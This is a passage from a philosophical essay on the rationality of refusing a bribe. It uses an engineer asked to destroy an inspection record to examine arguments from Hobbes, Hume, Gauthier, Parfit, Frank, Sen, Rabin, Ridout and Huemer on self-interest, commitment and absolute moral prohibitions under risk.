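Hobbes also relies on a government that makes the punishment for breaking a covenant greater than the gain. In the engineer's case the punishment is too small. At a 10% chance of exposure, she would have to lose more than $900,000 if exposed for accepting to be unprofitable on average. A government could raise the penalty or catch more people, but the Foole could still ask why anyone should refuse whenever the expected penalty was less than the gain.

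### Hume's sensible knave

David Hume imagines a more careful opponent, the "sensible knave", at the end of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave accepts that honesty is the best policy in general, but thinks the wisest person "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". So he might take this bribe even though he would refuse some others.

Hume admits that it will be hard to convince anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer. Someone who feels no revulsion at such schemes has lost a considerable motive to be virtuous. Hume can only point out that the knave misses peace of mind, a sense of his own integrity and the satisfaction of looking back on his conduct. He thinks these are necessary to happiness, and that a knave gives them up for things of little worth.

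He also warns that knaves often intend to cheat only a little and in secret, then give in to temptation and get caught. If the engineer took a series of such bribes, each with a 10% chance of exposure, she would more likely than not be found out by the seventh.

So Hume's answer applies to an engineer who already cares about honesty. Losing her peace of mind may be worse for her than giving up $50,000, in which case refusing is in her interest. But he can only offer a warning about self-control to an engineer who would be untroubled after taking the bribe. This fits his view that reason alone cannot criticise what people care about.

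### Gauthier's argument

In the twentieth century the philosopher David Gauthier tried to give the Foole and the knave an answer that would work even for people who care nothing for others. An example from Edna Ullmann-Margalit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, shows why it is not enough to point out that honesty benefits everybody. Two gunners are defending a mountain pass. Each is safer running away, whatever the other does, but if both run the enemy will capture them, and both would do better if they both stayed to fight. They could make sure of this by chaining themselves to the gun. Perhaps morality works like the chain, but a gunner who can slip out of it still needs a reason not to.

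Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, distinguishes two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever serves her best at the time. A *constrained maximiser* keeps her part of a fair arrangement, even when she would gain by breaking it, as long as she expects enough other people to keep theirs that she will do better than if nobody cooperated. With people she expects to cheat her, she does whatever serves her best.

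His argument has four steps:

1. The aim of rationality is to do as well as possible.
2. People cooperate with those they expect to keep their word. If George can tell that Selma will stay at home when his crops ripen, he won't help with hers.
3. People are "translucent", meaning that others can see their dispositions imperfectly, but better than by guessing. So a constrained maximiser gets into more good arrangements than a straightforward one, and can expect to do better overall.
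4. It is therefore rational to be a constrained maximiser, and also rational to act as one, even when a particular act costs more than it brings in.

In the fourth step, Gauthier revises standard egoism by testing whether a disposition, rather than an act, is to a person's advantage. He counts an act as rational if it comes from a disposition that passes this test.

### How visible honesty has to be

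The third step depends on how well people can read each other. Suppose two people meet once, with payoffs from 0 to 1. If both cooperate, each gets 2/3, and if neither does, each gets 1/3. If one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheat gets 1 and the victim gets 0.

Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for an honest partner, while the straightforward one recognises her and cheats her.

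| She is | She meets | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Constrained | p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 1/3 |
| Constrained | Straightforward | q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1/3 |
| Straightforward | Constrained | q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/3 |
| Straightforward | Straightforward | 1/3 |

Weighting each row by how often the meeting happens gives:

Constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

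The constrained maximiser does better when rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq, which simplifies to:

p/q > (1 + r)/r

When half the population is constrained (r = 1/2), the ratio has to be more than 3, meaning that honest people must be over three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a cheat. If they recognise each other two-thirds of the time and fall for a cheat one-fifth of the time, the ratio is 3.33. A constrained maximiser then averages about 0.41 and a straightforward one 0.40, so honest people do slightly better.

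| Share of constrained maximisers | Ratio p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.33 |
| Almost 100% | 2 |

Honesty is therefore harder to justify where it is rare. If nobody could judge anyone else's character at all, *p* and *q* would be equal and honesty would never serve self-interest. The ring of Gyges would have the same effect if it hid its owner's character as well as his body.

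In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) objects that the argument applies only to a single person joining a population that follows rules without choosing them. The calculation does treat *r* as fixed. But if everybody is deciding what sort of person to be, *r* depends on those decisions, so nobody can take it as given.

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a similar idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments even when each would earn more by not cooperating. Game theorists usually assume that players are opaque, so a player who switches to cheating gives no sign of it. Translucent players think that others might notice the switch and react to it. People may think this way, but that would only explain their behaviour, not settle whether cheating would be irrational for someone who knew that others wouldn't notice.

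### Parfit's reply

Even if being honest pays, refusing a particular bribe may not. Suppose a responsible post is worth $200,000 more to the engineer over her career than the job she would otherwise get, and employers have a 30% chance of spotting a candidate who would take a bribe. Being corruptible would then cost her $60,000 on average. If one engineer in ten ever receives an offer like hers, being corruptible would bring in only $5,000 on average, so she is better off being incorruptible. But when the offer comes, she already has the post, and refusing costs her $50,000 on average.

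Gauthier would call the refusal rational because the disposition behind it was a good one to have. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In an example he takes from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier objected that the crazy acts were useful because they convinced the robber that the man was insane. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so the acts achieve nothing. They still come from an advantageous disposition, so Gauthier's view implies that they are rational, which is very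 hard to believe.

Gauthier might restrict his claim to dispositions that are still doing some good. Parfit tests several versions of the claim with a story about two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and regularly threatens to use it, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats and letting this show. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

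At first Gauthier accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat too. Later he held that a person need not stick to a disposition once she knows that acquiring it made her life worse. Parfit answers that the disposition may have saved the man's life last year, so acquiring it was good for him on the whole, even though keeping the coconut will now kill him. To avoid the conclusion that ignoring the threat is rational, Gauthier would have to say that a disposition justifies an act only if having it is in the person's interest when he acts.

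That would undermine much of his argument. Being trustworthy benefits us while we are negotiating, but we sometimes have to keep one agreement when we are not negotiating another. A thirty-year-old engineer who will be applying for responsible posts for decades may still be benefiting from her honesty when she is offered the bribe, but an engineer who retires on Friday is not.

Gauthier also replies to Hume's knave that a person with the right disposition is *not able* to take advantage of the exceptions. Parfit answers that if only our own desires and dispositions stop us, we could have acted otherwise in the sense that matters. If the man on the island cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut, this may excuse him, but it doesn't make his fatal refusal rational.

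Gauthier also claims that we would do better if we believed his theory. Parfit accepts this for the sake of argument but denies that it makes the theory true. For example, a demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the person doing it is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. Gauthier himself had said that such a demon would make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality.

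These objections seem right, and they leave the egoist in an odd position. Parfit points out that, according to standard egoism, we should also acquire advantageous dispositions if we can. On the figures above, an egoist would advise a young engineer to become someone who can't be bribed, and would then be correct, by egoism's standard, to call her irrational for refusing a bribe.

### Conscience as a signal

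The economist Robert Frank avoids Parfit's objection because he doesn't need to claim that each honest act is rational. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), he argues that emotions commit people to acts they would not choose by calculation, and that people who have these emotions can do better. The rewards of cheating come immediately, while the penalties are distant and uncertain. Guilt also comes immediately, so it can outweigh a temptation that a less emotional person would give in to.

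Being honest by disposition brings an advantage only if other people can recognize it. Frank thinks they can, at least partly, because feelings show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. He and two colleagues later found that students who talked for half an hour before playing the prisoner's dilemma once predicted each other's choices better than chance. But he does not expect everyone to become honest. If almost everyone were honest, nobody would bother to check and cheats would prosper. As cheats became common, checking would be worth the trouble again.

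The online essay *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* gives a similar evolutionary explanation, using another of Parfit's cases. A driver will rescue a hitchhiker stranded in the desert only if she can see that he will pay her once they reach town. By then, paying can no longer do him any good. But only people who would pay get out of the desert, so such situations select for minds that do. The essay suggests that, to those people, paying simply feels like something they *should* do.

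On this account, the engineer's aversion to the concealment may reflect a trait that usually benefits her, even if it costs her $50,000 this time. The trait may also have deterred earlier offers, because a briber who thought she was sure to refuse, and might report him, would not have risked asking. But explaining where her conscience comes from does not settle whether she should obey it now. If she could suppress it for an afternoon without anyone noticing, egoism implies that she should.

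### A bribe is also a bargain

Gauthier and Frank both explain why a person benefits from being a reliable partner, and the briber is looking for one. The engineer must destroy the only copy of the record and keep quiet for years. He can't easily check that she does, so an engineer who would take the money and secretly keep a copy is no use to him. If her face shows that she always keeps her side of a deal, she is more likely to get the offer. The inequality for *p* and *q* doesn't depend on whether the cooperation harms anybody else, so it applies to criminals looking for accomplices as well as to honest farmers. Guilt can also make someone a reliable accomplice, since people feel it about letting down a gang.

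To rule this out, Gauthier has to rely on his restriction to *fair* arrangements. He argues that a constrained maximiser should keep only bargains that are close to fair, because if others know she will settle for anything better than nothing, they will offer her little more than nothing. This protects her from a bad deal, but it does not protect the bereaved families from a deal that suits both her and the briber.

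He does have a condition that covers them. Under it, people may not improve their own position through dealings that worsen someone else's, and this limits what each person can fairly bring to a bargain. The briber and the engineer would both gain by hiding the truth from the families, so a constrained maximiser has no obligation to keep the bargain and should not make it.

But Gauthier needs to show that accepting this limit is in the engineer's interest. An engineer who keeps every bargain, including crooked ones, gets all the opportunities of one who keeps only fair bargains, and the bribes as well, unless honest people can tell the difference and avoid her. Employers and clients have good reason to avoid her, because the next record she sells might be one they depend on. But the families may have nothing to offer her and no way to exclude her from anything. Gauthier accepts that his theory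 has no place for rational constraint without mutual benefit, so it is unclear why a self-interested engineer should care about the families' position in particular.

His argument applies better to a bargain she has already made. Her employer pays her, and the public trusts her signature, on the understanding that inspection records are genuine. She benefits from the same arrangement whenever she uses a lift or crosses a bridge that another engineer has inspected. The briber is asking her to cheat on this arrangement. If it is fair, a constrained maximiser would refuse for the same reason that Selma helps with George's harvest.

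This keeps the limit to fair bargains from being arbitrary, but Parfit's objection still applies, since she may already have received most of the benefit. Her reason to refuse would also depend on what her colleagues do, because a constrained maximiser keeps to an arrangement only if she expects enough others to do the same. In an industry where most engineers sold their records, Gauthier's argument would no longer give her a reason to refuse. If she still refused, knowing that nobody would ever trust her more for it, she would have to be acting on something other than her own advantage.

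## Acting on principle rather than for a result

An engineer who gains nothing by refusing the bribe may still be trying to achieve something, such as getting the truth to the bereaved families. But suppose she knows that a colleague will shred the record tomorrow if she doesn't. The families will learn nothing either way, and the manager will get away with it. If she still refuses, her critic can fairly ask what she was trying to achieve.

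### Weber's two kinds of rational action

The German sociologist Max Weber called acting on principle, whatever the result, *value-rational*. It is one of four kinds of social action he distinguishes in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, after his death. A person's action is value-rational when she consciously believes that a way of behaving has ethical, religious or other value for its own sake, and acts on that belief "independently of its prospects of success". Her action is *instrumentally rational* when she uses her expectations of things and other people as means to ends she has calculated. The other two kinds are action from emotion and from tradition.

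The engineer's refusal could be any of the four types. It is instrumentally rational if she thinks a 10% risk is too high, or hopes for a better offer. If she throws the briber out in a rage, she acts from emotion. If she refuses only because engineers at her firm always have, she acts from tradition. Her refusal is value-rational if she has thought about what honesty requires of her and acts on it, even though the record will be gone by tomorrow night.

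Weber says that value-rational action always looks irrational from the instrumental standpoint. The more absolute the value, he writes, "the more 'irrational' in this sense the corresponding action is", because someone who devotes herself to a value unconditionally pays less attention to consequences. He means irrational only in the instrumental sense. He still counts the act as rational, since the engineer knows which value she is acting on and plans her conduct around it, unlike the engineer in a rage. So a critic can cite him only to show that her refusal fails a test designed for acts that aim at results. Weber was classifying how people act and did not say which test they ought to pass.

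### Three things "preference" can mean

An economist might reply that the engineer simply preferred to refuse. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, argues that this answer avoids the question. Economists who infer preferences from choices then use those preferences to explain the choices, so an egoist, an altruist and a militant all maximise their own utility as long as they choose consistently. Sen accepts that the theory has some content, because people could choose inconsistently, but in practice it is hard to tell inconsistency from a love of variety or a change of taste.

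In *Commitment as Motivation*, Ann Cudd reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reads Sen as replacing "preference" with three separate concepts: choice, underlying motive and welfare.

| Sense of "preference" | What "she prefers to refuse" means | How we could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | She refuses when she could accept | Watch what she does |
| Motive | Something moves her to refuse | Ask her, and compare her other choices |
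| Welfare | Her life goes better if she refuses | Look at how her life goes |

A person can refuse a bribe without being better off for it. An economist who treats refusing the money and being better off without it as the same thing will conclude from the refusal that she is better off, although we have only seen her turn the money down.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two motives that involve other people, *sympathy* and *commitment*. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sympathy ties a person's welfare to other people's, so she can act on it while pursuing her own welfare. Sen calls such behaviour egoistic in an important sense. Commitment, he writes, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

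If the engineer refuses because she could not bear to meet the families, she acts from sympathy. If she expects to sleep soundly whatever she does, and refuses because hiding the truth from them would be wrong, she acts from commitment. If she is worried only about the $400,000, she acts from ordinary self-interest.

Many people would feel bad about the families and also think the concealment wrong, which makes their motives harder to sort. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that acting from sympathy differs from acting on principle in the reason a person acts on, not in how much welfare she expects. This fits Butler's point that feeling better afterwards is no evidence of a selfish motive. We could ask whether she would take the bribe if a pill could remove all her distress. If she would, she was refusing it out of sympathy.

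Commitment is not always admirable. Cudd points out that Sen also includes loyalty to a class, a community or an occupation, and that the cause may be a bad one. An engineer who destroyed the record without being paid, out of loyalty to her firm and at some risk to herself, would also be acting from commitment. So commitment can explain how someone might rationally choose against her own welfare, but it does not establish whether she chose well.

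Sen thinks that one ranking of options cannot represent a person's welfare, her moral judgments and her actual choices all at once. He calls the person in economic models a "rational fool decked in the glory of his one all-purpose preference ordering". The economist John Harsanyi had already proposed that people have two rankings, one ethical and one personal, but this doesn't settle what they should do when the two conflict. Sen proposes that people also rank their rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) gives the example of the wish "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more". Someone with that wish may order the vegetables, although she would enjoy the lamb more, because she would rather be a person who ranks vegetables first. Similarly, the engineer may rank the money first for her own welfare and still act on the ranking she would most like to have.

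Sen does not say which ranking should rank highest, and he accepts that economists cannot measure commitment from choices alone. They would also need introspection and discussion, so they might have to ask the engineer why she refused.

### Whether she must be serving her own goals

Commitment in this first sense is compatible with having a goal. An engineer who gives up her own welfare so that the families can learn the truth is still pursuing something she wants to bring about. In later work, from 1985 on, Sen goes further. He separates three assumptions that economists often combine when they call people self-interested, which Cudd sets out:

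| Assumption | What it means | An engineer who does not fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | Her welfare depends only on what she consumes | She is miserable when she thinks of the families |
| Self-welfare goal | Her only goal is her own welfare | She wants the families to learn the truth, even at her own expense |
| Self-goal choice | She always chooses whatever best serves her own goals | Refusing serves none of her goals, and she refuses because it is the decent thing to do |

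Few economists mind giving up the first assumption, and many would give up the second. The third is more controversial. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen says that a person can reasonably follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of her own goals, even if those goals already include concern for others.

The philosopher Philip Pettit accepts that commitment is important, but objects that nobody intentionally acts on goals that are not her own, because an agent is a being that acts to achieve its own goals. He distinguishes two kinds of commitment. If a commitment changes the engineer's goals, she is pursuing her new goals when she refuses, and nothing unusual has happened. If it displaces her goals, so that somebody else's goal determines what she does, it is hard to see how the refusal is her act. Cudd says there would be something robotic or slavish about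 such a person.

Sen answered this kind of objection in 2007 and again in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), using the example of an airline passenger who is enjoying the sun from her window seat. Her neighbour asks her to pull down the shade so that he can see his computer game better. She thinks the game is silly and that he would be better off reading her newspaper, but she pulls down the shade. She has helped him pursue his goal without adopting it, and she has no general aim of helping people get whatever they want. She is following a norm of good behaviour that she approves of, which restrains her pursuit of her own goals.

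The example answers one version of the objection, that a person cannot make room for other people's goals without adopting them. The engineer, too, can refuse to deceive the families even if she thinks their lawsuit is misguided and hopes it fails. But Pettit can still say that the passenger pulls down the shade to achieve a goal of her own, which is to treat her neighbour considerately. Sen shows that the passenger's goal differs from her neighbour's, but this does not show that she has no goal.

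The economist and philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that takes everything into account, including a person's commitments. By this definition, the engineer who refuses on principle is acting on her preferences, but saying that she did what she preferred becomes less informative. Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen's claim by appealing to shared goals. An engineer might keep the record because "we" keep honest records, even if she has no such aim when she thinks only as an individual. That could be true of someone who identifies with her profession, but the engineer could also refuse alone, in a firm where everybody else sells records.

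Cudd tries to preserve goal-displacing commitment by widening the idea of agency. She thinks people can be agents when they respond to absorbed norms without consciously attending to them. In her example, Anil chooses a mango. He has a goal if he wants to impress his girlfriend with authentic Indian cooking, but he may instead choose it out of a habit of cooking the food of his homeland. Similarly, an honest engineer might turn down the bribe without ever seriously considering it. This "tacit" commitment does not cover the harder case for Sen, an engineer who thinks about the offer for a week and then refuses on principle.

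Neither side of this argument helps the critic much. On Pettit's view the refusal serves the engineer's own goals. On Sen's it may not, but he thinks a choice is rational if the reasons for it would survive the person's own critical scrutiny, and reasons unrelated to her goals might survive it too. She need not scrutinise her reasons each time, just as someone who always drinks decaffeinated coffee after dinner need not recall her sleepless nights every evening. The engineer also doesn't need an elaborate theory of who she is. *Identity Commitment and Morality* (2016) argues that to criticise a narrow focus on self-interest, we need only think of the self as capable of rational reflection and critical assessment, and need not define it by a principle of universalisation, as some Kantians do.

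Sen's test is permissive. He compares Mary, who pursues the social good at great sacrifice to herself, with Paul, who pursues only his own interest, and says that both may be rational if their priorities survive scrutiny. We might call Paul less *reasonable* without calling him less rational. By this test, an engineer could rationally refuse the bribe if she had Mary's priorities, or accept it if she had Paul's.

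### Moral preferences and moral constraints

The engineer's behavior can also depend on whether she is weighing a cost or respecting a limit. In the earlier calculations, she weighed the cost *m* against the money. The economist Matthew Rabin compares this with a model in which a person pursues her self-interest but will not do what her moral rules forbid (*Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, 1995). His example is somebody who likes grapes but suspects that the growers exploit farm workers. If she has a *moral preference*, she weighs the possible harm to the workers against her own enjoyment. If she has a *moral constraint*, she eats grapes freely as long as harm is unlikely enough, and otherwise eats none.

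Let *v* be the value of the activity to her, on a scale where the harm counts as 1 and *v* is always between 0 and 1. Let *q* be the probability that it does harm, and *y* the highest probability that her rule allows. Her utility if she goes ahead is:

Moral preference: v − q

Moral constraint: v if q ≤ y, and v − 1 if q > y

Because *v* is less than 1, the constrained person never goes ahead when *q* is above her limit. Rabin shows that if *y* equals *v*, the two people make the same choice whatever they believe about the harm. Someone who knows their beliefs and watches them choose cannot tell which one is constrained.

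The difference between the two kinds of engineer appears when they can influence what they believe. Suppose the engineer is not sure that destroying the record would hurt anyone, because the accident may have had a cause that no inspection would have found. She puts the probability of harm at 30%. The bribe is worth 0.4 to her, after allowing for the risk of exposure, and her limit, if she has one, is also 0.4. Either kind of engineer would accept. But a technical report on her desk would settle the question, and she could read it in a minute.

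| What she does | Moral preference | Moral constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts without reading | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reads, then accepts only if there is no harm | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |

The engineer with a moral preference reads the report. The engineer with a constraint doesn't, because her conscience is already clear and reading it could only change that. She therefore has a 30% chance of doing harm, while the other engineer does none.

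If the probability of harm is 60%, both engineers would refuse without more information, and both would like to know more, but they would choose different advisers. An accurate expert is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to either of them. A lenient expert always approves destroying a harmless record, and also approves it four times in nine when it would do harm. He approves two-thirds of the time, and when he does, the probability of harm is exactly 40%. That is just within the constrained engineer's limit, so he is worth about 0.27 to her, more than the accurate expert. He is worth nothing to the other engineer, because after he approves, the gain and the expected harm cancel out.

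Rabin sums up the difference by saying that people "pursue preferences; they seek to circumvent constraints". The difference also affects how others can influence them. If an engineer with a moral preference ignores a report that would take her no effort to read, reading it would not have changed her decision. But an engineer with a moral constraint may well change her decision if a colleague puts the report in front of her. Rabin also suggests getting people to settle their moral views before they know where their interests lie.

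However, Rabin's constrained person must either be unaware that she is avoiding information or not mind. He shows that if she holds herself fully responsible for how she forms her beliefs as well as for what she does, she behaves much like someone with a moral preference. The law applies a similar standard when it treats a company as negligent for deliberately avoiding evidence that its product is dangerous.

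This limits how well Rabin's constraint models acting on principle. Sen's airline passenger approves of the norm she follows, so she has no reason to hope her neighbour doesn't mind the glare. Rabin's constrained engineer treats her rule as an obstacle. She may refuse the bribe just as firmly, but if she spent the previous week looking for an expert to tell her the record was harmless, we should hesitate to say she refused on principle.

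### Refusing for want of an excuse

Sarah Ridout develops a related idea in *A Model of Justification* (2020). In her model, a person has a "true preference", which is what she would choose if she never had to justify herself to other people or to her own better self. She also has in mind a set of rankings that she thinks a good and reasonable person might hold. She then chooses in two steps:

1. She keeps every option that at least one of the justifiable rankings puts first.
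2. From those, she picks the one that her true preference ranks highest.

Ridout uses the model to explain a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues. People could watch a film in an empty room or in a room with a person in a wheelchair. They typically chose the empty room when the two rooms showed different films, whichever film was showing there, but not when both rooms showed the same film. A person who chooses this way can have circular preferences, like Maurice and his holidays. On Ridout's account, though, she consistently wants to avoid the person in the wheelchair, and a difference between the films gives her an acceptable reason to do so.

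A bribery experiment by Gneezy and colleagues (2016) fits the same pattern. Participants picked the funniest of several jokes, and the writers could offer to pay them for choosing theirs. The bribes influenced the choice only if participants saw them before they evaluated the jokes. Since reasonable people disagree about what is funny, participants could more easily persuade themselves that the better-paid joke was the better joke if they knew about the money before making up their minds.

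So a person may refuse a bribe only because she has no excuse for taking it. If the engineer thinks that no decent person would rank destroying the record as the best option, she will keep it, however much she wants the money. But the briber could offer her a well-paid post at a firm with vague rules about old files, on condition that she clears out the archive. A reasonable person might clear out an archive just to keep it tidy, and that may be enough of an excuse for her to accept.

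Another test is whether she would let someone else do the concealing. Ridout cites a study by Hamman and colleagues (2010) in which people made blatantly selfish decisions when an agent carried them out. If the engineer objects to hiding the truth, she won't leave the drawer unlocked for the briber's assistant either. In the case as described, the offer is explicit and she already believes concealment would be wrong, so she has little room for excuses. We therefore can't learn much about her motive from her refusal, because an engineer who only lacked an excuse to accept would also refuse.

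### What a goal has to be

The dispute between Pettit and Sen matters in the case of the engineer whose colleague will shred the record tomorrow. If a goal must be a result an act is meant to bring about, such as the families learning the truth, she has no goal in refusing. Sen is then right that people sometimes act without serving their goals. A critic who says that rational acts always serve a goal would then have to defend that claim, because the engineer denies it.

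If a goal is whatever a person intends for its own sake, then Pettit is right, and the woman who refuses the bribe has the goal of taking no part in the concealment. But this goal is unusual, because it has to be that *she* does not destroy *this* record *now*. If her goal were that as few records as possible be destroyed, she would be willing to destroy this one to stop two colleagues from destroying theirs. If it were that she herself destroy as few as possible over her life, she would destroy this one if that would somehow prevent her from destroying two next year. A person who acts on principle would typically refuse both trades.

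Refusing is then itself the achievement of her goal, rather than a means to it. The critic cannot say that she chose an ineffective means, since she has achieved the goal even if someone shreds the record a day later. He can say that she has other goals, such as a comfortable old age, and ask why this one should take priority. Or he can criticize her ends by saying that the goal is not worth having.

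## Refusing at any price

An engineer who keeps the record because she refuses to take part in hiding it might still agree for a large enough bribe. Suppose the briber keeps raising his offer, while the penalty stays at $400,000 and the chance of exposure at 10%. A bribe of B dollars then brings her 0.9 × B − 40,000 dollars on average. Let *m* be the sum she would mind losing as much as she minds taking part. Each refusal shows that *m* is at least as large as her average gain from that bribe.

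| Offer | Average gain, and so the least *m* that fits a refusal |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $860,000 |
| $10,000,000 | $8,960,000 |
| $1,000,000,000 | $899,960,000 |

These figures again assume that every dollar counts equally to her. Refusing a million dollars is rare but creates no new problem. An engineer whose *m* is $900,000 would refuse that offer and accept $1,050,000. An *absolute refusal*, which no sum would change, is different, because no value of *m* exceeds every figure the second column could contain.

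A critic might therefore call it irrational to refuse every bribe, however large. Even if that is true, it does not count against refusing $100,000, since an engineer who would take no less than $2 billion would also refuse $100,000.

### The axiom that an absolute refusal breaks

One consideration has *lexical priority* over another if no amount of the second can outweigh the first. The term refers to dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. Huemer (2010) gives several examples in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Kant held that one must keep a promise whatever the consequences, Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit, and Cardinal Newman held that a single minor sin is worse than any amount of worldly suffering. An engineer who refuses a bribe at any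 price ranks her options first by whether they involve hiding the crime, and considers the money only to break ties.

Her ranking violates continuity, one of the four axioms behind expected utility. In outcome A she gets $1,000 and hides nothing, in B nothing changes, and in C she gets $1,000 for hiding a crime. She prefers A to B and B to C, so continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good to her as B. But she ranks any gamble with even a tiny chance of C below B, and a gamble with no chance of C is just A, which she ranks above B, so no gamble is exactly as good to her as B.

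Making *m* infinite does not help. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith describes a doctor with three medicines that would all cure a patient. Their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If a death is infinitely bad, any chance of one is infinitely bad too, so the calculation ranks the medicines equally, even though the doctor should obviously give the third.

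We can avoid this by giving each option two scores, one for concealment and one for money, and comparing the money scores only when the concealment scores are equal. According to Stefánsson, "lexical utilities" of this kind satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. So the critic's charge rests on continuity alone, which already looks doubtful when an outcome is terrible. Smith is not convinced that every sensible ranking must obey it. The more serious objection concerns what the engineer would have to do about small risks.

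### The argument from risk

Suppose the engineer's firm offers her $1,000 to spend a weekend shredding old files that nobody has to keep any longer. There is a one-in-a-million chance that one of them is the only evidence of some crime. Suppose that she, like most people, would take the work. If she values a chance of concealing a crime by multiplying *m* by the probability, then one-millionth of *m* is at most $1,000, so *m* is at most about $1 billion. A bribe of more than about $1.11 billion should therefore change her mind, so her refusal was never absolute.

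She could accept this conclusion, as Huemer thinks she should. On his view, if she has a reason of weight W against an act that would certainly do a wrong, she has a reason of weight p × W against one that would do that wrong with probability p. Justice and other people's rights can still matter so much that only extreme benefits outweigh them. He asks what evidence there could be for an absolute prohibition rather than a very strong one. The engineer might struggle to give any, since nobody will ever offer her a billion dollars.

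If she insists that she has no price, she could turn down the weekend's work, but she would also have to avoid everything else that might hide a crime, including most of what engineers do. Huemer points out that almost any act might break a forgotten promise. If she must never run such a risk, everything she could do is wrong. Lexical utilities have the same problem, because an engineer who ranks options first by the chance of concealment would spend her last dollar to reduce it from two in a billion to one in a billion.

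She could also make the more promising reply that knowingly hiding a crime is a different kind of act from taking a small risk of hiding one. Hiding a crime unknowingly and hiding one knowingly are different outcomes. The weekend's work shows only that she does not mind the first very much, so it sets no limit on how much she minds the second.

Someone who refuses a bribe on principle is not trying to minimise her wrongdoing over a lifetime, so her principle does not require her to leave her profession. A critic might object that she should leave if she must avoid knowingly hiding a crime no matter what, because every job carries some chance that a future briber will tempt her into it.

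The case is harder when she does not know what she is destroying. Suppose the briber hands her a sealed envelope and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the record is inside. How likely must it be before her refusal becomes absolute? If any chance is enough, she must again avoid every risk. If only certainty is enough, the briber can put the record in one of a hundred envelopes, fill the others with blank paper, and pay her to shred ninety-nine picked at random. Her absolute refusal would not apply, even though the record would have only a 1% chance of surviving. Huemer raises the same difficulty for people who prohibit only intentional harm to the innocent, since a person can intend to harm somebody without being sure that he is innocent.

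### Drawing a line

The obvious compromise is a threshold. She might refuse at any price if the chance that she is hiding a crime is above, say, 5%, and otherwise weigh that chance against the money. One objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, is that any such figure looks arbitrary. But many sensible rules, such as speed limits, include an arbitrary number.

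Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raises a deeper problem. Two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier above it. Suppose it is right to kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims, but absolutely wrong to kill someone who endangers others by accident. Nobody knows whether either skier is acting deliberately. If each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and you may shoot someone whose chance of innocence is below 5%, then you may shoot each skier considered separately. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84%, so apparently you may not shoot both.

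Judging each shot as a separate act does not seem to solve the problem. If a single bullet could kill both skiers, that one act would carry a 7.84% risk, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters. The engineer would face the same puzzle if she had two envelopes, each with a 4% chance of containing evidence of a different crime. She would be allowed to shred them one after the other, but not together.

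Thresholds violate a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If a person may do one thing whether or not she does another, and may do the other whether or not she does the first, then she may do both. The principle does not apply to a bomb-disposal officer who may cut either the red wire or the blue wire but would set off the bomb by cutting both, because she may cut each wire only if she does not cut the other.

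A defender of thresholds can deny that the two acts are independent, because the threshold applies to the total risk a person has run. Huemer tests this reply on criminal trials. Suppose that the acceptable risk of punishing an innocent person is 1%, and that courts are a thousand times more cautious, convicting only when the chance of innocence is below one in 100,000. After a million convictions close to that limit, they will almost certainly have punished someone innocent, so a threshold on total risk would rule out almost any system of justice. If instead each person counts only the risks she has run, a juror who has served before would need stronger evidence to convict than a first-time juror in the same trial.

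Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, suggest counting the risk to each potential victim separately, because the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces only a 4% risk of wrongful death, so you may shoot both. This works for the skiers, but Huemer shows that it gives a worse result in another case. Suppose the highest permissible risk is 10% and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or fire a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million people. Nobody in the cities faces a risk above 10%, so the theory favours the missile, which is certain to kill a million innocent people.

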